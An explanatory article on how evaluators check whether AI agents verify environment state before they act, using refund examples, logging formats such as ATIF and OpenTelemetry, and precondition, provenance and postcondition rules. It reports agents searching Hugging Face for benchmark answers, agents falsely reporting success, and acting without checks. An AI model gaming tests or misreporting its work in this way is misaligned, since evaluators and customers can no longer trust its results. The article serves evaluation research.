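# How evaluators test whether AI agents check their environment before they answer or act

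## What does it mean for an agent to check before it answers?

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It calls tools, reads what they return, and continues until it gives an answer or stops. An agent can use its tools to open files, query a customer database, run commands on a computer or load web pages. Companies now use agents to write software, answer customers and carry out research. When an agent needs a fact, it can look it up with a tool, or it can state whatever seems likely from its training and the conversation so far. Both can produce the same answer, so a reader who sees only the final answer often cannot tell whether the agent looked the fact up. Evaluators, the people who test agents, have to check the record of the run.

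### The loop and its record

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, describes the loop in the documentation of its Agent SDK, a software package for building agents. The model receives a prompt, general instructions and a list of tools. It replies with text, one or more tool calls, or both. A tool call is a structured request to run a named tool with given arguments. The software runs the tool and returns the result, the observation, to the model, which decides on its next step. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call. In the documentation's example, a user asks the agent to fix the failing tests for a file named auth.ts. The agent runs the tests and sees three failures, reads the source file and the test file, edits the source file, runs the tests again, and reports that all three now pass.

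The files, databases, web pages or machines that the tools reach make up the environment, and the facts that hold there at a given moment are its state. Yao, Shinn and colleagues (2024), in *τ-bench*, a benchmark for customer-service agents, gave this a compact formal description. The contents of a database form the state s. Neither the agent nor the simulated customer can see s directly. The agent can only take an action a through a tool, and a fixed function turns the old state and the action into a new state and an observation:

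T(s, a) = (s′, o)

A read call leaves the state unchanged (s′ = s), so it is useful only for the observation o that it returns. A write call changes the state. The benchmark's retail shop has six read tools, such as one that fetches the details of an order, and seven write tools, such as one that cancels an order. Write calls also return observations, so an agent that acts without looking may still learn something from them. In the retail shop, for example, a request to exchange an order that has not yet been delivered returns an error and changes nothing. In the benchmark's airline, the tools do not enforce several of the rules on changes and cancellations, so a call that breaks those rules can still succeed. The written policy requires the agent to make sure that the rules apply before it makes the call.

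Reading is harder to distinguish from writing when tools are general-purpose. Anthropic's SDK treats its file-reading and search tools as read-only and its shell tool, which runs arbitrary commands, as one that modifies state. But many shell commands only inspect files or other state. In the auth.ts run, the agent checks by running the tests through the shell, so the check goes through a tool classed as modifying state. An evaluator who wants to count read calls has to look at the command as well as the tool's name.

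A trajectory is the ordered record of one run, also called a "transcript" or "trace". *AgentCanary* (2026), a framework for testing the security of agents, defines it as a sequence of user queries, tool calls with their arguments, tool results and agent replies. Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, a guide for engineers who build tests, also includes the model's reasoning. Under either definition, the order of events matters as much as their content, because a read call is a prior check on a fact only if it establishes that fact before the agent acts on it or asserts it.

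### Before a claim, before a change, after a change

An agent can check before it asserts a fact, before it changes something in the environment, and after a change to see whether the change took effect.

The retail policy in τ-bench requires checks before claims and before changes. It forbids the agent to make up information that neither the customer nor the tools have provided, and it requires the agent to check an order's status before cancelling, modifying, returning or exchanging anything. Checking before a claim protects whoever relies on the answer, while checking before a change protects the environment. The stakes are often higher for changes, because the agent can correct a wrong sentence in its next message but may have no way to take back a payment or restore a deleted file.

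Checking after a change is most familiar from programming. Anthropic's *Building verification loops in Claude Code with skills* (2026) describes the usual coding session as a cycle in which the agent gathers context, acts and verifies the results, using signals such as tests, type checkers and runtime errors. The check also matters in customer service. *Demystifying evals for AI agents* points out that an agent may announce that it has booked a flight when the airline's database holds no reservation.

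One call can serve more than one purpose. In the auth.ts run, the second round of tests checks whether the edit worked and also supports the agent's closing claim that all tests pass. If the agent had made the same claim after the edit without rerunning the tests, the claim might still have been true.

### Four runs of one refund

Suppose a support agent is told to refund order 4821 if the returned parcel has arrived, and to say whether it has.

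In all four runs, the agent issues the refund and says that the parcel has arrived. In run A, it first reads the return status, which is "received". In run B, it doesn't read anything first. In run C, it first reads the return status, which is "not received". In run D, it first reads only the order record, which holds no information about the return. The parcel has arrived in every run except C.

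| Run | What the agent reads first | Has the parcel arrived? | Outcome evaluation | Test for "any read call first" | Can the answer be grounded? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Return status: "received" | Yes | Pass | Pass | Yes |
| B | Nothing | Yes | Pass | Fail | No |
| C | Return status: "not received" | No | Fail | Pass | No |
| D | Order record, silent on the return | Yes | Pass | Pass | No |

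Outcome evaluation scores a run by its final answer or the state it leaves behind. Runs A, B and D all pass because they end with the same correct sentence and the same justified refund. Trajectory evaluation scores a run by the steps the agent took. A crude version checks only for a read call before the refund, so it fails B but passes C and D. A and D pass both tests, even though D is no better founded than B. Telling A from D requires comparing what the agent read with what it then did and said.

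A claim or an action is supported if it follows from observations already in the trajectory. In run A, the record contains the word "received", and both the refund and the statement follow from it. Run B has no observation that could support a claim or an action. Run C has one, but it supports the opposite conclusion, and the observation in run D is about something else.

A claim or an action is dependent if it would have been different had the observation been different. It is grounded if it is both supported and dependent. Run A may be grounded, but its trajectory alone shows only that it is supported. Suppose one agent refunds only when the return status is "received", while another reads the status but refunds regardless. When the parcel has arrived, both agents can produce identical copies of run A. When the status is "not received", the first agent declines the refund and the second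 produces run C. Showing dependence therefore requires other evidence, such as a second run with a changed observation.

An agent's action can also depend on what it read without being supported by it. The agent in run D might not have issued the refund if the order record had shown that order 4821 did not exist. The refund would then depend on what the agent read, even though nothing it read was evidence about the parcel.

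Because of timing, a single run can also contain both supported and unsupported steps. If the agent issues the refund, then reads "received", and then says that the parcel has arrived, the statement is supported but the refund is not, because the trajectory contained nothing about the parcel when the agent paid. None of the four runs contains a check after the change. If the agent also told the customer that the refund had gone through, it would need an observation to support that claim, such as a success message from the refund tool or, better, a new read of the refund record.

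Three more terms describe what can go wrong. The missing check in runs B and D is a silent fault, a faulty step that can't be seen in the final outcome. If the shop requires its agents to read the return status before every refund, B and D are also corrupt successes, because they pass outcome evaluation even though the agent broke the required procedure. Run C is a false success, in which the agent reports that it did the job properly although the task failed.

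Failed runs are also worth reading. *Projecting the Emerging Mindset of SWE Agent*, a 2026 study of coding agents, notes that an incorrect result can still contain evidence of where the process went wrong. Outcome evaluation records only that run C failed. The trajectory shows that the agent had the right fact and acted against it, a problem that probably needs a different remedy than an agent's failure to look at all.

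### Why evaluators look past the outcome

The simplest reason to check is that a lucky guess will be wrong when the state differs. Suppose an agent receives a hundred requests like the one about order 4821, and the parcel has arrived in ninety of them. An agent that always refunds without looking scores 90%, and each of its ten failures is a refund that the shop should not have paid. *Transect* (2026), which deals with long evaluations of agents, connects this problem with construct validity, which is whether a test measures the intended capability or an artefact of its own set-up. If every parcel in a test set had arrived, the test would measure little more than whether an agent is willing to issue refunds.

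Repeating a test does not necessarily show whether an agent checks. Yao and colleagues introduced pass^k, which measures consistency as the chance that all of k independent trials of a task succeed, averaged over tasks. If c out of n trials of a task succeed, the estimate for that task is the number of ways to choose k trials from the c successes, divided by the number of ways to choose k from all n. But every trial of a task starts from the same database, and only the wording of the conversation varies. An agent that always behaves as in run B succeeds in every trial on order 4821, so c = n and its estimate is 1 for any k. It would fail a second task with the same wording but an undelivered parcel.

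Outcome evaluation is better evidence that an agent checked when the facts are hard to guess. In one τ-bench task, a customer wants to return a water bottle and to know how much money two different options would save. To pass, the agent must make exactly one write call, with the right order number, ten-digit item number and credit card, and its messages must contain the figures 54.04 and 41.64. An agent could not plausibly guess all of these, so a pass is good evidence that it read the order and the product data. By contrast, an agent that says "The parcel has arrived" without looking will be right whenever the parcel is there. Yao and colleagues acknowledge that even on the harder tasks a full score may not be sufficient for a successful run, since the agent might, for example, return the item without the explicit confirmation that the policy requires.

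Task completion has nevertheless remained the standard measure. In their survey *Evaluation and Benchmarking of LLM Agents*, Mohammadi, Li and colleagues (2025) call it predominant and essential, but note that it sometimes gives little insight into why agents fail. More recent work puts greater weight on the steps agents take. In a summary of their paper *Emerging Trends in AI Agent Evaluation*, Chen, Rabanser and colleagues argue that evaluators must examine the entire trajectory as well as the final outcome, partly because agents with access to tools and environments can take shortcuts.

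*Holistic Agent Leaderboard*, an earlier paper from the same group (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025), provides an example from 21,730 runs across nine models and nine benchmarks. The researchers inspected the logs with the help of a language model and found agents that searched for the benchmark on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets, instead of solving the task. An agent that finds an answer key this way has made a read call, and its answer may follow from what it read, but it hasn't looked at what the question was about.

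Scoring the outcome and reading the transcript can also give quite different results over a large set of episodes. In *When Evaluators of AI Agents Disagree*, Im (2026) ran 2,160 episodes in τ²-bench, the successor to τ-bench, and compared the benchmark's scoring of the final state with the verdicts of a model judge, a language model that reads the transcript and decides whether the agent succeeded. The two agreed on only 56.2% of episodes, which is a reason not to substitute one method for the other. The judge is not necessarily the better method, since it passed nearly all of the 11 episodes in which the agent made a forbidden write.

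Anthropic's guide *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes a serious case against grading steps. It warns that tests which demand particular tool calls in a particular order are too rigid, because agents regularly find valid routes that the test's designers did not foresee. It advises that grading what the agent produced is often better than grading the path it took. Yet the guide's example test for a refund agent requires a call that verifies the customer's identity, and checks whether the reply is grounded in the results of a policy lookup. The objection is strongest against tests that require a fixed sequence of calls. An agent might use the return status, the carrier's tracking page or a warehouse log to learn that the parcel for order 4821 has arrived. A criterion can accept any of these sources, so long as the agent saw the evidence before it paid, and still reject runs B and D.

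## How is a run recorded, and what does the record miss?

To apply such a criterion, an evaluator needs a record of what the agent read and when. The software around the model writes that record, and the people who configure the software decide which details to keep. If they leave out the arguments or the result of a tool call, a careful run and a careless one may look the same.

### Run A as a log

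In run A, the agent reads the return status before it refunds order 4821. The log below starts at step 2 because step 1 is the user's request.

| Step | Start and end | Call ID | Tool and arguments | Observation | Message to the user |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10:30:02–10:30:03 | call_1 | get_return_status, order 4821 | Status: "received" | None |
| 3 | 10:30:05–10:30:06 | call_2 | issue_refund, order 4821 | Refund accepted | None |
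| 4 | 10:30:08 | None | None | None | "The parcel has arrived." |

A header would identify the run, the agent that made the calls, and the versions of the model, the prompt and the tools.

The step numbers show that the read came before the refund, and the call IDs link each observation to the call that produced it. An evaluator needs the arguments as well as the tool name to tell whether the agent looked up order 4821 or order 4812. The evaluator also needs the observation to distinguish run A from run C, in which the status was "not received" and the agent paid the refund anyway.

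The log also needs a field for errors. If the status lookup had timed out, the log would still show a read call before the refund, but the agent would have learnt nothing about the parcel. Start and end times show which calls overlapped and how old a reading was when the agent relied on it.

A log is evidence about one combination of model, prompt and tools, so the version of each matters. But two logs can differ even when the versions are the same. In Snowflake's *Evaluate and Gate a Lending Agent with Cortex Agent Evaluations*, a vendor's guide that uses synthetic data, the agent changed which tools it called on 11 of 40 questions between runs with the same setup, while the average scores moved by at most 0.03. An evaluator who sees a check disappear after an update therefore needs the version numbers and several runs of each version before blaming the update.

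### Traces, ATIF files and session files

Traces come from ordinary software monitoring. A span is a timed record of one operation, and a trace links the spans of a run into a tree. *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans*, part of the open monitoring standard OpenTelemetry, defines one kind of span for a model call and another for a tool execution. The tool span has fields for the tool's name, the call ID and the type of any error. The model span has separate fields for the model the developer requested and the model that responded.

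Recording the arguments and results of tool calls is opt-in. OpenTelemetry advises against capturing instructions, messages and model outputs by default, because they are often large and sensitive, and regulations may restrict their storage. Default traces of runs A and C would therefore both show a status lookup followed by a refund. Even with recording switched on, the result field is only for calls that succeeded. After a failure, the tool span may keep only a category such as "timeout" and not the full message that the model received.

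OpenInference is another schema for these spans. Arize, a company that makes monitoring tools for AI systems, uses it in a procedure for judging trajectories. Code extracts the tool calls from a trace in order, then gives a model judge the name and arguments of each call, the user's request and the definitions of the available tools. The list of calls does not include observations, so the judge would receive the same material for runs A and C.

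The Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF), from the agent evaluation framework Harbor, records a whole run in one structured text file. Harbor's *Agent Trajectory Format (ATIF)* explains that each step has a number, a timestamp and a source, such as the user or the agent. An agent's step can also hold a message, the model's reasoning, tool calls and their observations, and each observation includes the ID of its call. Harbor's validator checks, among other things, that the steps are in sequence and that observations refer to calls recorded in the file. A file can pass even if the software that recorded the run left out a call.

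Harbor generates ATIF files for Claude Code, Codex, Gemini CLI and other coding agents. Transluce, an AI research lab, offers code that imports these files into Docent, its tool for examining agent runs. How a program writes the file can affect which runs an evaluator sees. According to NVIDIA's *Advanced Guide* on ATIF export, the company's exporter keeps events in memory until the developer asks for the file, so a run that crashes before then could be missing from the results.

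Coding agents also keep their own session files. SyFI's *TraceLab*, a University of Washington collection of coding-agent sessions, reports that Claude Code and Codex store these files in folders on the user's machine. The files cover everyday work as well as tests, but privacy limits what users can share. The rows users contribute to TraceLab include tool names and timings but omit commands, file contents and file paths. A researcher can count reads and edits from these rows, but can't match a read to the file the agent later edited.

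One run can leave more than one kind of record. Honeycomb, a monitoring company, notes that Claude Code can emit OpenTelemetry data in addition to session files. Session files can also be converted to ATIF, but Harbor describes only loading the original file as lossless, and that works only with the agent that wrote the file. Evaluators who work from converted files should probably keep the originals.

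### Which calls count?

A model's tool call is only a request. The software may run it, refuse it or hold it until a person approves, and a call that runs may still fail. The tests described in Pydantic's *Agentic Evaluators* apply fixed rules to traces and never count a call that the software held back. All but the one that limits how many calls an agent may make also leave out failed calls by default. Arize's procedure selects the model spans that contain tool calls, so it seems to list requests whether or not they succeeded. If the status lookup fails and the agent issues the refund anyway, Arize's list would include the lookup before the refund, but Pydantic's tests would not count it by default.

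Counting only completed calls can also hide a fault. Suppose the agent requests a refund without reading anything and a permission rule blocks the payment. A log of completed calls would show nothing wrong, but the attempt is evidence that the agent would have paid without checking. A log that keeps every request and marks it as blocked, failed or completed covers both cases.

Pydantic's tests cannot detect tools that run on the model provider's servers, such as Anthropic's web search, because these produce no local span. An agent that used such a search to find the parcel on the carrier's tracking page would appear to have paid without checking. The tests also return a failing result when no spans are available. Pydantic attaches an explanation, but an evaluator who looks only at average scores would count the logging fault against the agent.

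Shell commands cause a different problem, because one call can contain several reads and writes. Suppose the shop keeps return records in files and has a script that pays refunds. An agent could run either of these commands:

- `cat returns/4821.json; ./refund.sh 4821`
- `grep -q '"received"' returns/4821.json && ./refund.sh 4821`

The first command prints the return record and then pays the refund, whatever the record contains. The model sees the status only after the payment. The second command pays only if the record contains the status "received". The model again doesn't see the status before the payment, but the payment depends on it because the agent wrote the condition into the command. A log that keeps only the tool's name shows one shell call in both cases. Even with the full command, a rule that only requires a read before a write would pass both.

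Agents can also delegate work to sub-agents, which make their own tool calls. Pydantic's tests count those calls along with the main agent's. The exporter in NVIDIA's *Agent Trajectory Interchange Format (ATIF)* writes one file for each top-level run, with nested agents included. *atif*, an unofficial Python package for version 1.8 of the format, also supports embedded sub-agent trajectories. If a log omitted these calls, a run in which a sub-agent read the return status would look like run B, in which no agent read anything.

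One sub-agent may read the status and never report it, while another agent pays the refund. A flat list that includes sub-agents' calls would still show the read before the refund, so the evaluator has to know which agent made each call and what it passed on to the others. OpenTelemetry's list of fields for a tool span contains no agent ID. Axiom, another monitoring company, puts the ID on the agent's own span, so the evaluator may have to follow the tree up from the call to find it. NVIDIA's *nat.atif* software library adds ancestry and timing data to each ATIF step.

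### What had the model received?

A model can request several calls in one turn, before it receives any of their results. If it requests the return status and the refund together, a flat log may list the status first and make the run look like run A, even though the model requested the refund before the status came back. A read counts as a prior check only if the model received its result before the turn in which it acted.

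Agents make several calls in one turn often enough to matter. In TraceLab's public data, steps with at least one tool call averaged 1.4 calls for Codex and 1.2 for Claude Code. ATIF keeps all calls from one step in the same list. An evaluator who flattens the file into a sequence of tool names can no longer tell which calls came from the same step.

A result can also reach the model and later drop out of its context, the text that the model receives on each call. Coding agents compact, or shorten, the context when a session grows long. Suppose an agent reads a file at step 5 and edits it at step 90. The log contains a prior check, but by step 90 the model may have had only a summary of the file, or nothing. SyFI found major compactions at 0.2% of the steps that followed a tool result in Claude Code and 0.6% in Codex. These rates are low per step, but the average Codex session had about 131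 steps.

OpenTelemetry's field for input messages provides the most direct evidence of what the model had in its context. It holds the chat history sent to the model on each call, in order. The field is opt-in, and the recording software may shorten the messages before storing them. The log may therefore show only part of a file that the model received in full, and a model judge that reads the log could miss the relevant line. A long run may also continue in another file. The ATIF code from Go (2026), the programming-language project, has a field that refers to a continued trajectory. An evaluator who opens only the later file could miss a check in the earlier one.

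Logs also differ in how much of the model's reasoning they contain. ATIF has a field for it, but a provider may return only a summary or nothing. Whether an action is supported depends on the observations, so missing reasoning does not affect it. But when an agent skips a check, an evaluator without the reasoning may be unable to tell whether the agent overlooked the rule or decided that an earlier message had already answered the question.

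### Google's tests of a plugin

Google met several of these problems while developing a plugin for coding agents. In September, *Introducing the Google Cloud Developer Plugin for AI Coding Agents* (Lee, 2026) described Google's plugins as installable bundles of skills, which are written instructions for particular kinds of task, and MCP servers, which connect an agent to outside tools. On 16 October, Google published four lessons about evaluation from this work, and the Japanese technology outlet ITmedia reported them.

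Google first gave its model judge only the agent's final answer. In a test with 11 prompts, the judge marked three runs as failures even though they had met the criteria. ITmedia gives the example of a task to clean up unneeded cloud resources, which requires the agent to check a command's syntax before running it. If the agent checks the syntax but doesn't mention it in the answer, the judge has no evidence of the check. Google concluded that judging the process requires a record of the tools, commands and parameters the agent used.

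Three runs are too few to estimate how often this happens, but other test software has the same limitation. Pydantic's standard model judge receives the input, the output and the expected output, and a developer has to write extra code to show it the tool calls. Pydantic's example of that code passes on only the names of the tools. Anthropic's *Test plugins with evals* describes one grader in which a second model judges the reply against a rubric, and another that tests whether the agent called a particular tool. For a criterion like the syntax check, the test of tool calls is safer. A judge that reads only the reply could also make the opposite mistake and pass an agent that falsely claims to have checked the syntax.

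Google's second lesson was that logs should show the turns and which calls ran in parallel. In one case, an agent loaded a skill that explained how to search the documentation and started searching in the same turn. The harness, the software that passes information to the model and runs its tools, delivered the skill's instructions only in the next turn, so the search ran before the model had received them and did not follow them. A simple chronological list of calls makes this hard to see, and the model appeared to have ignored the instructions. Training a model to follow instructions more closely would not fix this problem, because the instructions arrived too late.

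A log also ends where the run ends. In some of Google's live tests, a permission error stopped the agent, so the evaluators could not see what it would have done next. Google therefore ran a second kind of test, in which the agent had no credentials and only described the steps it would take. For one task that a permission error had cut short, the agent's plan left out the organisation's policies and the need for an administrator's approval. About half of Google's most important findings came from comparing the two kinds of test. A plan is weaker evidence than a log, though, because an agent may plan to check for approval and then skip the check when it has real credentials.

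### What no log contains

Even a complete log of run A, including the full text given to the model before each step, shows only that the word "received" was in the model's context when it requested the refund. The log does not show whether the model used the word, since an agent that refunds every order could leave the same log. Reasoning text does not settle the question either. A model can write that a refund is due because the parcel has arrived, even if it would have issued the refund with any other status.

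## How is "check before you act" written as a rule?

A log contains the agent's calls, their results and the order of both, so a rule about checking has to be based on those. The simplest rule compares the agent's calls with a reference sequence, a list of calls that the test's author considers correct.

### Matching a reference sequence

An exact match requires the agent to make the same calls as the reference, in the same order, with no extra calls. An in-order match requires every reference call in the reference order but allows other calls in between. An any-order match requires every reference call but allows extra calls and any order. Precision and recall give partial credit. Precision is the share of the agent's calls that appear in the reference, and recall is the share of the reference calls that the agent made.

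The reference, taken from run A, is to read the return status of order 4821 and then issue the refund. Suppose another agent reads the order record, issues the refund and only then reads the return status. It fails the exact and in-order matches because it issued the refund before reading the status, but it passes the any-order match. Its precision is 2/3 because two of its three calls appear in the reference. Its recall is 1 because it made both reference calls, even though it checked the return status too late to inform the refund.

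| Run | Calls, in order | Exact | In-order | Any-order | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late check | Order record, refund, return status | Fail | Fail | Pass | 2/3 | 1 |
| A | Return status, refund | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| B | Refund | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1 | 1/2 |
| C | Return status, refund | Pass | Pass | Pass | 1 | 1 |
| D | Order record, refund | Fail | Fail | Fail | 1/2 | 1/2 |

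Run C gets a perfect score on every measure because its agent made the right calls. The agent then acted against the answer those calls returned, but the measures compare only the calls, so this doesn't lower the score.

LangChain, which makes software for building agents, offers tests of this kind in its agentevals package. The strict mode requires the same tool calls in the same order as the reference, and LangChain suggests it for cases such as a policy lookup that must come before an authorisation. The superset mode works like an any-order match. The subset mode rejects only calls outside the reference, so run B would pass. By default, two calls match only if their arguments also match.

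*TRAJECT-Bench* (He, Dai and colleagues, 2025) applies reference matching to 5,670 queries and 1,228 tools from fields such as travel, finance and music. Some queries need a set of independent calls, and others need a chain in which each call uses the result of the one before. The benchmark's exact match compares only tool names, so looking up the wrong customer order would still match. A separate score compares the arguments, and another, called inclusion, measures recall.

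The queries with independent calls come in two versions. The simple version states what the user needs, while the hard version only implies it, for example by asking for hotels with a good record instead of a list sorted by review score. Claude 4 scored 0.846 on exact match for the simple versions and 0.445 for the hard ones. Claude 3.7, an older model, scored 0.135 on exact match for the hard versions but 0.554 on inclusion, so it typically made about half of the required calls and seldom all of them. Scores fell most steeply as the reference grew from three tools to five. These models are too old for their scores to describe current agents, but the gap between exact match and inclusion shows how much a result can depend on the matching rule.

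He et al. also list redundant calls as failures. In one case, a model that needed information about Zurich's airport also fetched the codes of all airports. Exact matching penalises this call, but it would equally penalise an agent that read the return status twice to be sure before paying.

A more serious objection is that a task can have several valid paths. He et al. reduced the problem by removing tools that duplicated others, but a real shop can't always do that. If an agent pays after reading the carrier's tracking page instead of the return status, its precision and recall against run A are both 1/2, the same as run D's.

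Specifying what the agent must have learnt before it acts is easier than listing every acceptable sequence of actions, because the list grows quickly. If a refund depended on two facts with three possible sources each, there would be nine combinations of sources, and eighteen sequences if the agent could check the facts in either order.

### The precondition rule

A precondition is something that must be true before a write call. Suppose a write at step t relies on a fact f about an object x. The write passes only if it satisfies three clauses:

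- **Evidence:** at an earlier step s, a successful read reported a value v for f of x, and the model received it before requesting the write.
- **Value:** v permits the write.
- **Freshness:** f of x did not change between s and t.

For the refund, x is order 4821, f is whether the returned parcel has arrived, and the only value that permits payment is "received". We assume the status stays the same during each of the four runs.

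| Run | Evidence | Value | Freshness | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Pass | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| B | Fail: no read | Not applicable | Not applicable | Fail |
| C | Pass | Fail: "not received" | Pass | Fail |
| D | Fail: the order record is silent on the return | Not applicable | Not applicable | Fail |

Runs B and D fail the evidence clause, and run C fails the value clause. The evidence clause also rejects a lookup of order 4812, a lookup that timed out, and one that the agent requested in the same turn as the refund. It accepts the tracking page because it specifies a fact rather than a tool.

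The freshness clause makes no difference in any of the four runs. It would catch a fifth run in which the agent reads "received", a warehouse worker discovers that someone scanned the wrong parcel and corrects the status to "not received", and the agent then pays.

To turn the rule into code, someone has to list which facts each write relies on, which values permit it, and which observation fields report those facts. Gaps in these lists produce false alarms. Althoubi (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, had this problem with a program that checks shell commands before they run. It caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also rejected 10.0% of valid ones. All 198 false alarms came from valid options that the program had failed to extract from the tools' help text. Similarly, a refund rule that omits the tracking page from its list of sources would wrongly fail a careful agent that checked there.

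### Stale readings

The log records the agent's own writes, so a program can often work out when one of them made an earlier reading out of date. The log may not record changes by other people or programs. To detect those in a test environment, the evaluator can compare the state at the time of the read with the state at the time of the write. On a live system, the evaluator can compare the record's version numbers instead. If the record has no version number, the evaluator may have to set a maximum age for readings, based on a guess about how quickly the facts change.

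A coding agent's own edits can make its earlier reading of a file out of date. For example, an agent might read a file, add a line near the top, and then replace lines 80 to 85 using the line numbers from its first reading. The text it meant to replace is now on lines 81 to 86.

Althoubi measured what happens to such edits, using 640 edits to 224 Python files and determining the correct result of each in advance. He wrote each edit in several formats, shifted lines or changed the indentation in the files, and then applied the edits. After a shift of one line, edits by line number never produced the correct result, and they corrupted 99.1% of files without an error message. Neither edits that quote the exact text to be replaced nor diffs, which quote the surrounding lines, ever corrupted a file silently. If the quoted text was no longer there, the edit failed and the agent would have received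 an error.

The 99.1% figure comes from testing a format under a deliberate disturbance, without an agent, so it doesn't estimate how often agents work from stale readings. Quoting the text exactly succeeded in only 17.6% of the disturbed trials. A looser match that tolerated small differences succeeded in 97.7% but put the change in the wrong place in 2.3%. That error rate rose to 39.3% when an edit had several parts.

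An edit that quotes the old text has a built-in check, because it takes effect only if that text is still in the file. The shell command that paid a refund only if the return record contained "received" worked the same way. An edit by line number has no such check, so the evaluator has to confirm that the agent read the file again after it last changed.

Another edit format names a whole function to replace. Even in undisturbed files, 12.7% of these edits changed the wrong function because two functions had the same name. A freshness check would not prevent these errors, which come from misidentifying the object x.

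### Where the arguments came from

An agent may have good reason to act and still invent the arguments in its call. The provenance rule requires every argument to come from the prompt or an earlier observation. In τ-bench's water-bottle return, for example, the agent has to supply a ten-digit item number. If the number appears nowhere in the trajectory before the call, the agent made it up.

Rezaeian, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Prefix Executability*, combined provenance with other tests in a program that needs no model judge. The program replays a run call by call. It checks that the tool exists, that the arguments have the right form, that any value the call refers to is available and current, that the agent has obtained the information it needs, that the preconditions hold, and finally that the environment accepts the call. Available values can come from the prompt, the results of earlier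 accepted calls, or the initial values visible to the benchmark. Those initial values make the test looser than the strict provenance rule, since they could include a value that the agent never read.

One of the paper's examples shows why checking where a value came from is not enough. An agent trying to delete a contact gives the contact's phone number where the tool expects a stored identifier. Both are strings, and a simple search of the trajectory would find the phone number if the user had supplied it. The environment rejects the call because no contact has that number as its identifier. The agent then searches for the phone number, gets the right identifier, and deletes the contact.

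Rezaeian and colleagues record the position F of the first invalid call in a run of T calls, with F = T + 1 if every call is valid. The share of the run before the first error is

(F − 1) / T

In the contact example, F = 1 and T = 3, so the score is 0 even though the agent completed the task. Later valid calls cannot raise it. Taking a different valid route does not lower the score, so an agent that searches first and then deletes the contact scores 1 without having to match a reference.

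An agent can make invalid calls and still complete its task. In one test, Llama 4 Maverick wrote a plan and followed it without a prior check. It succeeded in 148 of 200 runs (74%), and 138 of those successes (about 93%) included an earlier invalid call. Only 10 runs had no invalid calls, and all 10 succeeded. When a model checked the plan before the agent started, 88% of runs had only valid calls and 79% succeeded. But plan checking had no consistent advantage on the airline and retail tasks of τ³-bench, a later version of τ-bench. Rezaeian and colleagues suggest that advance plans may become outdated there as the customer replies and the state changes.

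A valid call can do more harm than an invalid one. The failed deletion left the contacts unchanged, and the error message may have prompted the agent to look up the identifier. All four refund runs pass the provenance rule because their only argument is the order number, which the user supplied. If the refund tool pays without checking the return status, all their calls are executable too. The precondition rule is needed to detect unjustified actions like these, since the provenance rule only detects invented details.

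Arguments that the agent computes need separate treatment. If an agent refunds two items at 20 and 15 dollars, the total of 35 may not appear in any observation, and a text search would wrongly fail the call. A text search is also likely to wrongly pass calls that use common values, such as the number 1, which probably appears somewhere in most trajectories. The rule works best for identifiers such as order and account numbers. For totals, dates and other derived values, the program has to repeat the calculation.

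### After the write: true, false and unknown

A postcondition is something that should be true after a write. For order 4821, it could be that exactly one refund exists, for the right amount. The refund tool's response isn't always enough to confirm this, because the payment may have gone through even if the connection timed out.

In *Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (Mansoor, Phadke and Rana, 2026), the check has three possible verdicts. "True" means the postcondition holds, so no retry is needed. "False" means it does not hold, so the software can repeat the call. "Unknown" means the state is inconclusive, so the software waits and reads the state again.

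The third verdict, "unknown", is necessary because some databases show a change only after a delay. Suppose the refund tool times out and the agent immediately reads the refund record, which is empty. If the only verdicts were "true" and "false", "false" could lead to a second payment, and "true" could leave the customer without a refund. An empty record soon after the call should therefore count as "unknown". An explicit rejection, or a record that is still empty after the longest delay the system allows, is better evidence for "false".

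A postcondition also has to cover the whole intended effect. In an example from Mansoor and colleagues, a check that only looks for an invoice's row in the table would return "true" even if the row had no amount.

The test used a simulator with two tasks and Gemini Flash-Lite as the agent. In one task, the agent had to create a customer record, activate it and send exactly one welcome message. At the highest fault level, an agent without the check completed this task in 64% of runs and repeated an action in 72%. With the check, the rates were 100% and 20%. Each figure comes from 25 runs. The agent without the check was told to retry failed calls without looking at the state, so the comparison shows how much the check improves on blind retries, not on the model's default behavior.

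In a separate test, a version that checked but never retried did about as well as the full method, completing roughly 80% of runs compared with 72%. Blind retries completed 58%. Most of the benefit seems to have come from finding out that the action had already happened.

Evaluators also need the "unknown" verdict. If a log omits the result of the status lookup, the evaluator can't tell whether the refund met the evidence clause, and dropping the run could hide a fault. If 80 of 100 runs pass, 5 fail and 15 are unknown, the true pass rate lies between 80% and 95%, and the evaluator can report that range.

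### What can the agent, a gate and an assessor know?

Rules like these can be applied before a call runs or afterwards. A gate is a program that examines each proposed call and can refuse it. An assessor reads the log afterwards. In *Organising Trajectory Evidence for Language-Model Agent Assurance*, Huang (2026) uses a two-tier logic to set out what each can decide.

The outer tier describes recorded events and their order. In this notation, a simple refund rule is

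G ∀x (Exec(refund(x)) ⇒ O received(x))

G means "always" and O means "now or at some earlier point", so the formula requires that whenever the agent refunds an order x, some record has already shown that the parcel for x has arrived. Run A satisfies the formula, and runs B, C and D violate it.

But suppose the agent reads "received", reads the status again, sees "not received", and pays the refund anyway. The run still satisfies the formula, because the first reading remains part of the history. The inner tier handles this case by tracking which information is still valid. Each action is supported by an argument whose premises come from observations. When a new observation contradicts a premise, that premise and everything that depends on it become invalid, so the second reading removes the support for the refund.

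In Huang's example from a telecom benchmark, an agent reads twice that a customer has data left and tells the customer so. It then sells the customer extra data, which would make sense only if the data had run out. Huang calls an action "grounded" if the argument for it and everything that argument relies on still stand. The test checks only for this support, and Huang makes no claim about the model's internal beliefs, so an action can pass even if it didn't depend on what the agent read. The test also relies on an interpreter to turn the conversation into premises and arguments, and an error in that step can change the verdict.

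The agent chooses its action from the text it has received so far. Huang's gate has that text and the proposed call. The assessor has the whole log and sometimes extra information from the test, such as a list of faults that the designers introduced. Huang proves that a checker cannot be right about two situations that look the same to it but require opposite verdicts. In the run where a warehouse worker corrected the status after the agent had read it, the agent had the same text as in run A. A gate that used only that text would therefore have let the payment through, but one that read the database again would have stopped it. An assessor with the database's history can tell that the refund was wrong, but should not conclude that the agent ignored the evidence.

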